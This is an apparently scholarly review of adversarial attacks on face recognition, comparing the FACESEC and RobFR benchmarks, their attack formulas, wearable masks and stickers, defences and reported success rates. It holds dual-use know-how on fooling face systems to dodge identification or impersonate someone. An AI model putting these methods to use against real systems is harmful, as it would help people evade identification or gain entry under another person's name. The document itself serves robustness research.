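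A short model wrapper is enough to make a face system look like a classifier with two classes. It stores the reference embedding and the threshold, and returns two scores:

Z(same) = τ

Z(different) = D(x′, r)

The class "different" has the higher score when the distance exceeds the threshold. If the attacker's target is "different" and the margin κ is zero, the original Carlini-Wagner penalty becomes max(τ − D(x′, r), 0), which is what RobFR replaces it with. The standard cross-entropy loss for a matching pair becomes log(1 + e^(D − τ)). This loss increases with D, so its gradient has the same sign as D's at every pixel. FGSM and PGD therefore take the same steps as they would if the loss were the distance itself. The momentum attack does too, because it rescales each gradient before using it.

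For decision-based attacks, another option is to write a custom criterion that compares an embedding distance with a threshold. The criteria in Foolbox's documentation instead concern classes and their probabilities.

The two-score wrapper does not fully work with AutoAttack, whose DLR loss needs a third score. AutoAttack also passes later attacks only the images that earlier ones failed to break, so a wrapper that keeps its references in the original order would compare photographs with the wrong people. Attacking one pair at a time prevents this mismatch but is slow.

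Much of the remaining work lies outside the attack:

| Part of the evaluation | What a general library can supply | What someone must add for faces |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | FGSM, PGD, momentum, Carlini-Wagner | A two-score wrapper |
| Success test | Class-based criteria, or a slot for a custom one | A comparison of distance with threshold |
| Pairs and reference images | Batches of images with one label each | Lists of pairs, and code that keeps each reference with its image |
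| Alignment | Pixel normalisation and, in some libraries, gradients through preprocessing | A face detector, landmarks and an alignment step that passes gradients |
| Threshold | Nothing specific to faces | Calibration on unattacked pairs for each model and way of preparing images |
| Wearable shapes | The attack loop | Face-shaped masks, and code that fits them to each face |

The last row covers physically realizable attacks, which confine a digital change to something a person could wear. Tong and colleagues multiply the change δ by a mask matrix M, which is 1 where the attacker may alter a pixel and 0 elsewhere, so the network receives x + Mδ. A wrapper can do this, but someone still has to define the shapes of the glasses, stickers or face masks.

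Yang and colleagues therefore make a stronger case about evaluation than about attacks. Their tests start from aligned crops, so a user who copied that design could prepare the images once and then run a general library on them. That user would still need the pairs, the trained face models and a threshold for each model.

### What recent face studies use

Mahmoudifar's method chapter describes versions of FGSM and PGD written for pairs of photographs and mentions no attack library. The face detector and embedding network come from the facenet-pytorch package. The tests use 400 pairs that the system had judged correctly, and the attack changes only the first photograph in each. As in RobFR, the attacks modify aligned crops, so the results cover embedding and comparison but not detection.

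The attacker's largest budget in the thesis is 0.010, for pixel values that run from −1 to 1. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, this is 0.005, or about 1.3/255, so a reader who assumed that scale would think the budget was twice as large as it is.

Other recent studies differ mainly in what they compare the attacked face with. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) takes its face detectors from DeepFace, a face recognition package, and tests whether adversarial examples made with one detector still work with another. It measures the attacked face's similarity to the original photograph and, separately, its average similarity to nine other photographs of the same person. The second measure is closer to real use, since a system rarely has the exact photograph that someone altered. *AuraMask* (2026), which develops image filters against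 face recognition, also makes both kinds of comparison. For the second, it counts how many matching LFW pairs a system still recognises after MTCNN has cropped the faces. It leaves out non-matching pairs because its aim is to prevent recognition, so this test does not measure impersonation.

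## FACESEC: varying what the attacker knows, wants and can do

How often a face recognition system fails under attack depends on what the attacker changes, knows and wants. Tong and colleagues built FACESEC to vary these separately. The user describes an attacker with four settings and can change one while keeping the other three fixed:

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Perturbation type | Faint noise over the whole image, or bold changes to glasses, stickers or a face mask |
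| Knowledge | Nothing, the training data, the network's architecture, or both |
| Goal | Dodging or impersonation |
| Capability | A separate change for each photograph, or one change shared by several |

The settings allow 64 combinations (4 × 4 × 2 × 2), but Tong and colleagues did not test them all. They left shared changes for impersonation as an open problem.

The knowledge setting determines which model the attacker uses to develop the attack. Someone who knows both the training data and the architecture can attack a copy of the target. Anyone else has to build a substitute and rely on the attack transferring to the target. An attacker who doesn't know the architecture attacks models with four other architectures at once, and one who doesn't know the training data trains the substitute on different photographs.

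### One formula for noise and accessories

The same optimisation problem covers whole-image noise and wearable objects. For dodging on a closed-set system S, it is:

maximise L(S(x + Mδ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The mask matrix M marks which pixels the attacker may change. For noise, M is 1 everywhere and ε is small. For an accessory, M is 1 only inside the object's outline, and ε is large enough to allow any colour. On open-set systems, the distance between embeddings replaces the loss.

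A large change to a small area can do as much harm as a small change to the whole image. On the cat-and-dog model (s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃), changing all three pixels of the cat image by 0.05 lowered the score from 0.1 to −0.2. If M allows changes only to the third pixel but ε is 1, the attacker can lower that pixel from 0.3 to 0, which also brings the score to −0.2.

FACESEC uses PGD for noise and has three wearable attacks:

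- Glasses. The attacker chooses the colour of every pixel in a pair of eyeglass frames. This attack dates from 2016.
- Stickers. Rectangles on the forehead and both cheeks cover about 20% of the image. The attacker again controls every pixel, but in areas that matter less for recognition than the eyes do.
- Face mask. Cloth is too coarse for fine printing, so the attacker chooses only a grid of 8 by 16 colours. The software enlarges the grid to 80 by 160 pixels and warps its left and right halves to fit the face.

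The mask attacker therefore sets 384 numbers (8 × 16 × 3 colour channels), while the sticker attacker sets about 30,000. But the mask covers more of the face, and its grid takes up about a quarter of the 224-by-224 image before warping.

The published formula for the mask adds the grid's colours to the face underneath, so some facial detail could show through. A real mask would replace those pixels. For glasses and stickers, adding and replacing can give the same result, because the attacker can set each of their pixels to any colour.

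A physically realizable attack may not work in practice. *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) uses the term without considering whether the adversarial objects would print accurately or work from other angles, and no one wore such objects in the FACESEC experiments.

### What the attacker gains from knowing the architecture

The experiments cover VGGFace, FaceNet and three ArcFace models of increasing depth (ArcFace18, ArcFace50 and ArcFace101). The closed-set versions were trained on 150 photographs of each of 100 people and tested on one further photograph per person. The open-set tests use 100 photographs from LFW and another 100 of the same people as references. PGD runs for 40 steps with an l-∞ budget of 8/255, and the wearable attacks run for 200 steps.

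The table gives success rates for dodging on two of the closed-set systems, in per cent.

| System and attack | Knows nothing | Knows training data | Knows architecture | Knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, PGD | 83 | 83 | 100 | 100 |
| FaceNet, glasses | 13 | 16 | 90 | 100 |
| FaceNet, stickers | 1 | 1 | 92 | 100 |
| FaceNet, mask | 30 | 42 | 83 | 100 |
| ArcFace101, PGD | 81 | 78 | 86 | 96 |
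| ArcFace101, glasses | 3 | 3 | 26 | 98 |
| ArcFace101, stickers | 4 | 4 | 8 | 95 |
| ArcFace101, mask | 26 | 36 | 54 | 99 |

Tong and colleagues conclude that knowing the architecture helps an attacker much more than knowing the training data. Their main example, stickers on FaceNet, is the most extreme case. The stickers succeed on 92% of faces when the attacker knows the architecture and 1% when the attacker knows the training data. Averaged over the five systems, the rates are 40% and 3% for stickers, and 91% and 79% for PGD. On ArcFace50, PGD succeeds more often with the training data (90%) than with the architecture (81%).

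With 100 photographs, a rate of 1% means one success, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. Chance could easily explain a gap between 1% and 4%, but not one between 1% and 92%. Tong and colleagues report the full-knowledge attacks again as the starting point for their tests of shared changes, and some of the rates differ by up to three points between the two sets of results.

Two features of the closed-set design favour their conclusion. An attacker without the training data still gets other photographs of the same 100 people, so the handicap is mild. Each closed-set model also started from the public open-set network with the same architecture. An attacker who knew the architecture therefore probably trained a substitute from the same initial weights as the target, and may have ended up with a near-copy of it.

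The open-set experiments avoid the first problem because the public networks were trained on different datasets. PGD examples made on a FaceNet trained on other data fooled the original FaceNet 94% of the time. Examples made on one ArcFace model fooled another only about half the time, even though the ArcFace models share their training data. The conclusion therefore holds for PGD, but for stickers and masks the two kinds of knowledge were about equally useful.

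Impersonation was much harder without full knowledge. When the attacker knew nothing about the target, no wearable attack on closed-set systems succeeded on more than 2% of faces. With full knowledge, stickers succeeded on every face for VGGFace and FaceNet and on half for ArcFace101.

### Weak stickers or strong networks

A low transfer rate, like any failed attack, may only mean that the attack is poor. Attacking several substitute models at once and adding momentum raised PGD's success rate on closed-set FaceNet from 42% to 83%, but the sticker attack's only from 0% to 1%. Tong and colleagues describe improving transfer for glasses and stickers as an open problem.

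Later work suggests that FACESEC's sticker attack was weak. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a forehead patch using an ArcFace model and tested it on FaceNet, in an open-set test on LFW. Added digitally, the patch succeeded on 86.4% of pairs, while a plain grey rectangle succeeded on 15.9%. In the comparable test, FACESEC's stickers succeeded on 13% of photographs, close to the grey rectangle's rate. The comparison is rough because the two studies prepared their images differently, but FACESEC's success rates for stickers are poor evidence that a network can resist them.

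The grey rectangle is a control that separates the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of covering part of the face. Tong and colleagues report no such control, which matters more for masks. NIST (2020) tested 89 face recognition algorithms on photographs with ordinary masks added digitally. According to the security association ASIS International, the most accurate algorithms failed to authenticate about 0.3% of people without masks and 5% with them, and some otherwise competitive ones failed on 20% to 50% of masked images. FACESEC's masks succeed on 26% to 30% of faces on all five closed-set systems when the attacker knows nothing, but a plain mask might have done about as well.

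### One pattern shared by many faces

An attacker who can print only one mask needs a pattern that works for many faces. FACESEC looks for one by solving a max-min problem:

maximise over δ the smallest of L(S(xᵢ + Mδ), yᵢ), for i = 1 to N

At each step, the attack finds the face with the lowest loss, which is the one it is furthest from fooling, and changes the shared pattern to raise that loss. For example, one pattern might give three faces losses of 9, 8 and 0.1, and another might give them 5, 5 and 4.8. The first has the higher average (5.7 against 4.9), but a loss of 0.1 means the system gives the right person a probability of about 90%, so it still recognises the third face. In a system with 100 people, any loss above 4.6 puts the right person's probability below 1%, so someone else must rank higher. The second pattern therefore fools the system on all three faces, and the max-min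 rule selects it because its lowest loss is higher.

If one face is impossible to disguise, the rule can make the attack use all its steps on that face, leaving none for others that it could have disguised.

The table gives dodging success rates, in per cent, for patterns shared by 20 faces. Each cell gives the rate for the closed-set system first, then the open-set one.

| System | PGD | Glasses | Stickers | Mask |
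|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | 15 / 53 | 23 / 100 | 9 / 100 | 56 / 100 |
| FaceNet | 21 / 2 | 62 / 100 | 61 / 90 | 91 / 98 |
| ArcFace18 | 8 / 46 | 8 / 67 | 0 / 99 | 67 / 92 |
| ArcFace50 | 5 / 47 | 7 / 62 | 0 / 0 | 72 / 94 |
| ArcFace101 | 3 / 41 | 2 / 65 | 0 / 97 | 67 / 100 |

Masks succeed most often on every closed-set system, with 91% on FaceNet. That figure comes from only five patterns, one for each group of 20 in the 100 photographs. Each pattern was also tested on the same photographs used to compute it, so the result does not show that a pattern would work on a new photograph of the same face, let alone on a new face.

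The comparison with PGD may be unfair as well. Each step follows the gradient for one face. If Tong and colleagues kept their usual step counts, PGD averaged two steps per face in a group of 20, while the wearable attacks averaged ten. Too few steps could partly explain why PGD fell from 100% on single faces to 21% on closed-set FaceNet.

Two sets of numbers look wrong. The closed-set mask results for ArcFace18 and ArcFace101 are identical at all four group sizes (99%, 92%, 90% and 67%), which suggests a copying error. Stickers succeed against open-set ArcFace50 on 100% of faces in groups of 10 but on none in groups of 20, although they still reach 99% and 97% on the other two ArcFace models.

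Zolfi, Avidan and colleagues (2021) give a shared pattern a stronger test in *Adversarial Mask*. They optimised the average result over 100 people instead of the worst result, then tested the mask on people whose photographs they had not used. On a 100-layer ArcFace model that they had full access to, the mask cut the average cosine similarity to the right person from about 0.7 to about 0.1.

### Are open-set systems easier to attack?

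Tong and colleagues conclude that open-set systems are more vulnerable than closed-set ones. In the main paper, they base this on attacks against two of the five systems, made without any knowledge of the target. The figures are dodging success rates in per cent.

| Attack | VGGFace, closed-set | VGGFace, open-set | FaceNet, closed-set | FaceNet, open-set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 40 | 26 | 83 | 55 |
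| Glasses | 23 | 79 | 13 | 54 |
| Stickers | 5 | 56 | 1 | 13 |
| Mask | 26 | 67 | 30 | 62 |

All three wearable attacks succeed more often on the open-set systems, but PGD succeeds less often on both. When a pattern is shared across a group of 20, attacks succeed more often on the open-set system in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The exceptions are PGD on FaceNet and the doubtful sticker result on ArcFace50.

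Even so, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the kind of system, because the closed-set and open-set tests use different photographs and define success differently. An attacker dodging a closed-set system has to make one of the other 99 people score higher, while one dodging an open-set system only has to push the similarity below the threshold. FACESEC's strict threshold makes the latter easier.

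Like Foolbox's flags, FACESEC's success rate counts photographs that the system got wrong without an attack. These errors can't explain the FaceNet results, because shared PGD noise succeeded on only 2% of open-set FaceNet's photographs, so few of them can have been wrong beforehand. The lowest rate for open-set VGGFace is 26%, so more of its photographs could have been wrong without an attack.

A fairer test would use the same people and photographs for both kinds of system and repeat the open-set attacks at several thresholds, for impersonation as well as dodging.

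### A defence trained on rectangles

Tong and colleagues also tested DOA (Defense against Occlusion Attacks), a defence against wearable attacks that Wu and colleagues had proposed. DOA is adversarial training with rectangles instead of faint noise. For each training image, the software slides a grey rectangle across it to find where the rectangle raises the loss most, then uses PGD to fill the rectangle with an adversarial pattern. The network trains on the resulting image.

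Wu and colleagues tested DOA on a VGGFace model that recognised ten people. Ordinary adversarial training left the model with less than 40% accuracy under strong glasses attacks. Training with DOA made it much more accurate under these attacks, although that training used only rectangles. The DOA model also remained robust to patches covering 20% of the image.

FACESEC showed that this success was narrower than it seemed. After Tong and colleagues retrained all five closed-set systems with DOA, masks still succeeded on more than 70% of faces on four of them. The retrained VGGFace kept over 70% accuracy against glasses and stickers but was very vulnerable to masks. On FaceNet, by contrast, the masks' success rate fell from 100% to 24%, while glasses and stickers remained considerably more effective.

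Tong and colleagues attribute the failures to the kind of perturbation and the architecture. Size could also contribute, since the rectangles in the original DOA study covered about 10% of the image and the mask grid covers roughly a quarter. But size alone cannot explain why FaceNet resisted the largest accessory best. Retraining with bigger rectangles would show how much size matters.

Two of DOA's three inventors, Liang Tong and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik, also worked on FACESEC, which exposed a weakness in their own method. A later defence, *RADAP* (2023), is meant to handle a wider range of patches on both closed-set and open-set systems.

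### Simulated and worn accessories

Tong and colleagues argue that robustness to simulated accessories is a lower bound on robustness to real ones, because a real object must satisfy more constraints. This holds for the strongest possible simulated attack, but the attack used in a test may be weaker, as the sticker attack probably was. The argument also gives no estimate of how often an attack would succeed with a real accessory that someone wears.

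Zolfi and colleagues measured how much of their adversarial mask's effect came from covering the face. Thirty people walked along a corridor towards a security camera, once for each type of mask and once without one. The system recognised them in 74.8% of frames without a mask, 53.0% with a plain blue mask and 5.7% with the adversarial pattern printed on fabric. Covering the face accounts for about 22 points of the 69-point drop, and the pattern for the rest. The system required recognition in seven of ten consecutive frames to identify someone, and by that rule it failed to identify 29 of the 30 people in the adversarial fabric mask.

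Kaznacheev and colleagues filmed ten people wearing their forehead patch. FaceNet misidentified them in 92% to 99% of frames, depending on the lighting and the reference database, and ArcFace did so in 63% to 72%.

Worn attacks can work, but these results do not carry over to FACESEC's patterns. Zolfi and colleagues fitted their mask to a 3D model of each face and varied its position, brightness and contrast during the optimisation, whereas FACESEC fits a flat grid to a single photograph. More recent simulations also model lighting, viewpoint and how stickers bend, according to the survey *Face De-Identification* (2026). However, *From Pixels to Reality* (2026) notes that researchers still often test physical attacks only in digital setups, which do not reproduce how real cameras behave.

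### The released code

The public FACESEC code, which its developers describe as sample code, covers less than the paper. It has all four attacks, works on closed-set and open-set systems, and can compute shared patterns. But it supports only dodging and includes only VGGFace and FaceNet, so anyone who wants to repeat the impersonation or ArcFace experiments has to add those parts.

Transfer attacks in the code use one source model and one target, while the paper's main transfer results come from attacks that use four substitutes at once. With momentum, PGD reached 52% on closed-set FaceNet from the best single substitute and 83% from four, so a user who runs the code as supplied should expect a figure closer to 52%.

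The supplied test data also use the same 100 people for closed-set and open-set tests, whereas the paper used LFW for the open-set tests. The code is therefore better suited than the published results to comparing closed-set and open-set systems, though the definitions of success still differ.

To add a network, the user writes a file for its architecture and edits the function that loads models. New photographs have to go through face detection because the code takes faces already cropped to 224 by 224 pixels. When the program runs a transfer attack, it reuses any adversarial images already in the output folder. A user who changes the attack's settings should therefore choose a new folder, or the program may test the old images.

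## RobFR: a modular benchmark for face verification

RobFR compares many more face models than FACESEC, which compares different attackers on five face networks, but it covers a narrower range of attacks. Its attacks make small changes to the whole image, with the size of the change measured by the l-2 or l-∞ norm. Yang and colleagues used it to test 15 ordinary models, 9 models with defences and 2 commercial services, mainly on verification.

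### Four modules and the files between them

RobFR divides its code into datasets, face models, attacks and defences, and evaluations. The dataset module covers four public collections, which are LFW, YouTube Faces (video frames), CFP-FP (frontal views paired with profiles) and MegaFace. MegaFace is used to test whether a system can find the right person among up to a million other faces. For LFW, the user provides the photographs and a text file that lists the pairs. A script saves aligned crops in three sizes (112 by 112, 160 by 160 and 112 by 96 pixels) because the networks take inputs of different sizes.

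The model module loads a trained network by name and converts crops into embeddings. An attack takes that model, a pair of crops, a goal, a norm and a perturbation budget, and returns a changed version of the first crop. An evaluation module compares the changed crop with the reference image and logs one line per pair. RobFR's documentation lists three evaluation modules, "attack", "distortion" and "iteration". The names match measures in ARES, from the same university: success at a fixed budget, minimum perturbation, and success after a given number of steps.

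The project's page, *Face Robustness Benchmark*, shows part of a log from a dodging attack with FGSM on MobileFace, a network small enough for a phone. Each line gives the attacked crop, the reference image, their cosine similarity after the attack, the size of the change and whether the attack succeeded. The first four similarities are between 0.2093 and 0.2109, just below MobileFace's verification threshold of about 0.211, because the program searches for the smallest change that works. The sizes of those changes vary far more, from 1.05 to 4.20, and RobFR summarises them by their median.

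A white-box test takes one command, and a transfer test takes two. The first transfer command makes adversarial examples on a substitute model and saves them as PNG images with an annotation file. The second runs the target model on the saved images and writes a log in the same format as before. Since only files pass between the two commands, a user can test another target without repeating the attack. Images from a different library should also work if the user writes a matching annotation file.

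Saving an attacked face crop as a PNG rounds its pixel values to whole numbers. The project's example transfer test allows changes of up to 4 on the 0–255 scale, which rounding mostly preserves. The smallest successful changes in white-box tests are often below 1, so rounding could erase them. The white-box log refers to NumPy array files, which can store decimals.

According to the project's page, every module is easy to extend because the interfaces are independent, but the evaluation commands are less flexible. For example, `benchmark/lfw/FGSM_white.py` runs one attack on one dataset with one level of access, so someone who adds an attack probably has to write new evaluation scripts too. The project has no numbered releases, so researchers have to record which commit produced a result to make it repeatable.

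### Landmark-guided cutout

An attack that fits its substitute model too closely transfers badly, which can happen with faces when two networks rely on different features. If the substitute relies mainly on the eyes, the attack may concentrate its changes there, and a target that relies on the nose and mouth may still recognise the person. Yang and colleagues' landmark-guided cutout (LGC) hides random patches around facial landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, and chooses new patches at each step. The attack therefore has to find changes that work whichever features are visible.

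LGC adds this masking to the momentum attack:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓD(Mₜ ⊙ xₜ, r) / ‖∇ₓD(Mₜ ⊙ xₜ, r)‖₁

D is the distance between the embeddings of the attacked face xₜ and the reference image r. The mask Mₜ is 0 inside the hidden patches and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies it with the image pixel by pixel. The attack then moves each pixel in the direction of the sign of gₜ₊₁ to dodge, or the opposite direction to impersonate, and projects the result back into the budget.

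A hidden pixel cannot affect D, so its gradient at that step is zero. The gradients of the visible pixels also change, because the network processes a face with, say, no left eye. The values of the hidden pixels can still change, since the running total g contains their gradients from earlier steps.

LGC uses its mask only to calculate gradients. The finished adversarial example is a complete face that may have changed anywhere, whereas FACESEC's mask limits where the attacker may alter the image.

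RobFR also includes random cutout, under the name CIM, which places the patches anywhere in the crop. Many land on a cheek, hair or background, where they hide little that a network uses. If the landmark areas made up a fifth of the crop, about 4 of 20 random patches would be centred on landmark areas, compared with all 20 under LGC. Yang and colleagues found that LGC's examples transferred better than those from random cutout.

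*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method, DFANet, which randomly drops parts of the substitute model's internal features instead of parts of the picture. The effect is similar to attacking several substitutes at once.

### Accuracy without robustness

The project's page gives white-box results on LFW for 11 of the 15 ordinary models. The figures below are median minimum perturbations on the 0–255 pixel scale. RobFR divides the l-2 distance by the square root of the number of pixel values, so 0.79 means a root-mean-square change of 0.79 per value. The l-2 columns use the adapted Carlini-Wagner attack, and the l-∞ columns use BIM.

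| Model | Accuracy without attack (%) | l-2, dodging | l-2, impersonation | l-∞, dodging | l-∞, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 99.2 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 1.17 | 1.31 |
| SphereFace | 98.2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 1.06 | 0.92 |
| CosFace | 98.7 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| ArcFace | 99.5 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 1.53 | 1.20 |
| MobileFace | 99.5 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 1.44 | 0.94 |
| MobileNet | 99.4 | 0.62 | 0.44 | 1.22 | 0.83 |
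| MobileNetV2 | 99.3 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 1.17 | 0.91 |
| ShuffleNetV1 | 99.5 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 99.2 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 1.23 | 0.84 |
| ResNet50 | 99.7 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 1.59 | 1.05 |
| IR | 99.6 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 1.66 | 1.41 |

More accurate models are not much more robust. ArcFace makes far fewer mistakes than SphereFace on ordinary pairs, but a dodging attack on it needs an l-∞ budget only half a brightness level (out of 255) larger. ShuffleNetV1 is as accurate as ArcFace but can be fooled with a smaller change on every measure. An attacker who can change each pixel by 2/255 can fool any of these models on more than half the pairs, whether the goal is dodging or impersonation.

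### Defended models and commercial services

Defences differ much more. The next table covers dodging only. IR is the most natural comparison because it has no defence and has the same accuracy as the first two defended models.

| Model | Accuracy without attack (%) | FGSM, l-2 | BIM, l-2 | Carlini-Wagner, l-2 | BIM, l-∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR, no defence | 99.6 | 1.30 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.66 |
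| JPEG compression | 99.6 | 2.46 | 1.36 | 0.75 | 2.77 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 99.6 | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 2.00 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4 | 4.50 | 2.05 | 1.86 | 4.56 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 91.3 | 4.14 | 2.37 | 2.06 | 10.34 |
| TRADES | 91.0 | 4.37 | 2.70 | 2.38 | 10.59 |

JPEG compression nearly doubles the perturbation that FGSM needs, but the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeds with a slightly smaller perturbation than on the undefended network. A benchmark with only FGSM would therefore have overstated the defence's robustness. Reducing the number of brightness levels has almost no effect on the l-2 results. Random resizing and padding appears to help, but its randomness means the same image may produce different results on different runs, so its minimum perturbation is less certain than the others.

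Adversarial training has by far the largest effect on robustness. PGD training raises the median l-∞ perturbation for dodging to 10.34, compared with 1.72 for ArcFace-IR, an ordinary model that combines the IR network with ArcFace's loss. It also makes the model much less accurate on unaltered images. Its accuracy of 91.3% on LFW's 6,000 pairs means about 520 errors even without an attack, compared with about 24 for IR. A building that used the adversarially trained model to control entry would turn away staff or admit strangers far more often.

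*A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) attributes this kind of loss to distortions in the embedding space and reports that newer training methods reduce the drop in accuracy. Another option is to put a separate module in front of the unchanged face model. FaceGuard, for example, detects and removes adversarial noise, which preserves the original accuracy for legitimate users. The ARES results for JPEG and other input defences suggest that such a module would need to be tested with an adaptive attack before anyone relied on it.

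Yang and colleagues could not compute gradients for the two commercial services, so RobFR treats them as black boxes. They concluded that neither was acceptably robust. This is a useful warning that keeping a model secret does not protect it, but weak evidence about either service today, since a company can replace its model or threshold without telling anyone. *OODFace* (2024) tests 3 commercial services and 19 face models without an attacker, using 30 kinds of image corruption and change in appearance. It also finds weaknesses, so a service can have trouble with difficult photographs as well as deliberate attacks.

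### Whether impersonation is harder

In RobFR's white-box results, impersonation is mostly easier than dodging. In the paper's full table, the Carlini-Wagner attack needs a smaller l-2 change for impersonation than for dodging on 14 of the 15 ordinary models, all except FaceNet. Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe impersonation as harder, which is also the usual view. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, argues that it should be easier to look like any other person than like one in particular.

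The verification threshold can explain this. Suppose an attack changes the cosine similarity by a fixed amount c for each unit of change to the image. If matching pairs start at a similarity of s₁, non-matching pairs start at s₂ and the threshold is t, the changes needed are:

dodging = (s₁ − t) / c

impersonation = (t − s₂) / c

If the starting similarities are 0.70 for dodging and 0.05 for impersonation, both attacks need the same change in similarity at a threshold of 0.375. Impersonation is easier below that threshold, and ArcFace's threshold in RobFR is lower, corresponding to 0.284. RobFR's white-box results therefore describe models at thresholds chosen for accuracy on LFW, and do not show that one goal is harder in general.

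The usual view that impersonation is harder than dodging has better support when the attacker has no access to the target system. In FACESEC's closed-set tests without knowledge of that system, attackers wearing masks dodged recognition fairly often, but wearable attacks almost never achieved impersonation. Part of this difference comes from the closed-set task, in which the impersonated person's score has to be higher than those of 99 other people.

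Another likely reason applies to open-set systems too. A transferred change may push the target's embedding in a direction unrelated to the one the attacker intended. Dodging can still succeed if the embedding moves far enough, but impersonation requires it to move towards the stranger's embedding. Suppose the change adds a vector of length 2.5, at right angles to both reference embeddings, to an embedding of length 1. Rescaling the result to length 1 divides both similarities by √(1 + 2.5²), or about 2.7. The similarity to the right person falls from 0.70 to 0.26, below ArcFace's threshold, so dodging succeeds. The similarity to the stranger also falls, from 0.05 to 0.02, so impersonation fails.

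A successful impersonation does not guarantee a successful dodge either. In an ordinary classifier, an image that gets the target's label no longer gets its original one, but a face embedding can match two people at once. If two reference embeddings are at right angles, the point halfway between them, rescaled to length 1, has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, far above the threshold.

Zhou and colleagues found that in transfer attacks, adversarial examples often match both the attacker and the victim. They made impersonation examples on MobileFace, with an l-∞ budget of 10 and thresholds that accept one non-matching pair in a thousand. On two other networks, an average of 25.6% of the examples matched the victim. Only 2.2% stopped matching the attacker on one network and 18.2% on the other, an average of 10.2%, so at least 15% of the examples matched both people. On MobileFace itself,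 99.2% stopped matching the attacker.

Adding a dodging term to the attack's loss raised dodging success from 18.2% to 26.5%, while impersonation success stayed at about 26%. Zhou and colleagues then replaced the smallest changes in each example with new ones that favoured dodging. This raised dodging success to 32.5%, again with little effect on impersonation. Both rates matter to an attacker who wants to enter a building under another name and avoid being identified later. Each line of RobFR's log records one reference image and one similarity, so a user who wants to measure both rates also has to compare each impersonation example with the attacker's own photograph.

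### Larger networks and the MobileFace exception

Yang and colleagues also conclude that larger architectures are more robust. Comparing MobileFace with FaceNet is a good test of this, because MobileFace has about a million parameters and FaceNet has more than 20 million. MobileFace needs a larger change than FaceNet in dodging (0.71 against 0.54 in l-2) but a smaller one in impersonation (0.49 against 0.61), so the threshold may again be responsible.

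Adding the two changes roughly removes the effect of the threshold, because t cancels: (s₁ − t)/c + (t − s₂)/c = (s₁ − s₂)/c. Real networks do not respond at a constant rate, and the published figures are medians over different pairs, so the sums are only a guide.

| Model | Dodging plus impersonation, l-2 |
|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV1 | 1.01 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 1.04 |
| MobileNet | 1.06 |
| SphereFace | 1.06 |
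| MobileNetV2 | 1.07 |
| FaceNet | 1.15 |
| CosFace | 1.19 |
| MobileFace | 1.20 |
| ResNet50 | 1.34 |
| ArcFace | 1.43 |
| IR | 1.49 |

The six models RobFR uses to compare architectures support the conclusion. The two MobileNets and two ShuffleNets, all designed to be small, are near the bottom, while ResNet50 and IR are near the top. But MobileFace does about as well as CosFace and slightly better than FaceNet, so size cannot be the only cause. The models also differ in training loss and, in some cases, training data. A convincing test would train one architecture at several sizes on the same photographs with the same loss. Even then, the practical benefit might be small, because the gap between ShuffleNetV1 and IR is smaller than the gain from adversarial training.

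### Patches or small changes everywhere

RobFR and FACESEC disagree about which attacks make a fair comparison. Yang and colleagues argue that the result of a patch attack depends on the patch's position, shape and scale, so a test with one kind of patch may favour some models. By contrast, a limit on the l-2 or l-∞ norm applies equally to every image. Tong and colleagues argue that robustness to one type of attack may not carry over to another, and that face recognition needs tests with objects people could wear.

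FACESEC's results give both sides some support. It tests l-∞ PGD as well as the three accessories. In its open-set tests without knowledge of the target, PGD fooled VGGFace only about half as often as FaceNet, which makes VGGFace look more robust. But all three accessories fooled VGGFace more often than FaceNet, so the norm-limited test would have been a bad guide to which model resists them better.

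However, the size of the gap depends heavily on the accessory, as Yang and colleagues' objection implies. The gap is 43 points for stickers but only 5 for masks, and with 100 photographs, chance could easily explain a 5-point gap. These are also transfer attacks, so the gaps may partly reflect how closely the substitute models resemble each target.

FACESEC and RobFR both include PGD but use it differently. Tong and colleagues also tried the Carlini-Wagner attack and JSMA for FACESEC, but left them out because they were weaker than PGD or could not produce a pattern shared by many faces. When the attacker had full knowledge of the closed-set systems, PGD with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on 94% to 100% of faces for all five networks, so the results barely distinguish them. RobFR reports minimum perturbations, which can still separate models that all fail at that budget.

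An l-∞ budget does not constrain attacks on all models quite equally, because their input sizes differ. FaceNet takes crops of 160 by 160 pixels, which contain 76,800 colour values, while a network with 112-by-112 crops takes 37,632. The same budget therefore lets an attacker adjust about twice as many values on FaceNet. The advantage may be smaller than the count suggests, because many of the extra values come from enlarging the same photograph.

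Norm-limited tests are better for comparing defences against faint noise or checking whether a change to a network helps. Deciding whether a door camera can withstand a printed mask requires a test like FACESEC's, preferably with several shapes and positions and a plain mask as a control.

Some attacks fall outside both designs. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) attacked two adversarially trained networks from RobFR with generated faces instead of small changes to a photograph. It found that both were potentially vulnerable, as was a model with mathematically guaranteed robustness to small changes.

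*StyleAT* (2026) tests seven face networks against semantic attacks, which alter a face's appearance without limiting the norm of the pixel changes. With full (white-box) access to one network, RepVGG, the strongest settings of two of these attacks cut accuracy on the VGG-Face dataset from 100% to 32.0% and 17.4%. The less damaging attack transferred better, with an average success rate on other networks that was 86% of its white-box rate, compared with 68% for the other attack. A benchmark that ranked attacks only by white-box results would not show this difference.

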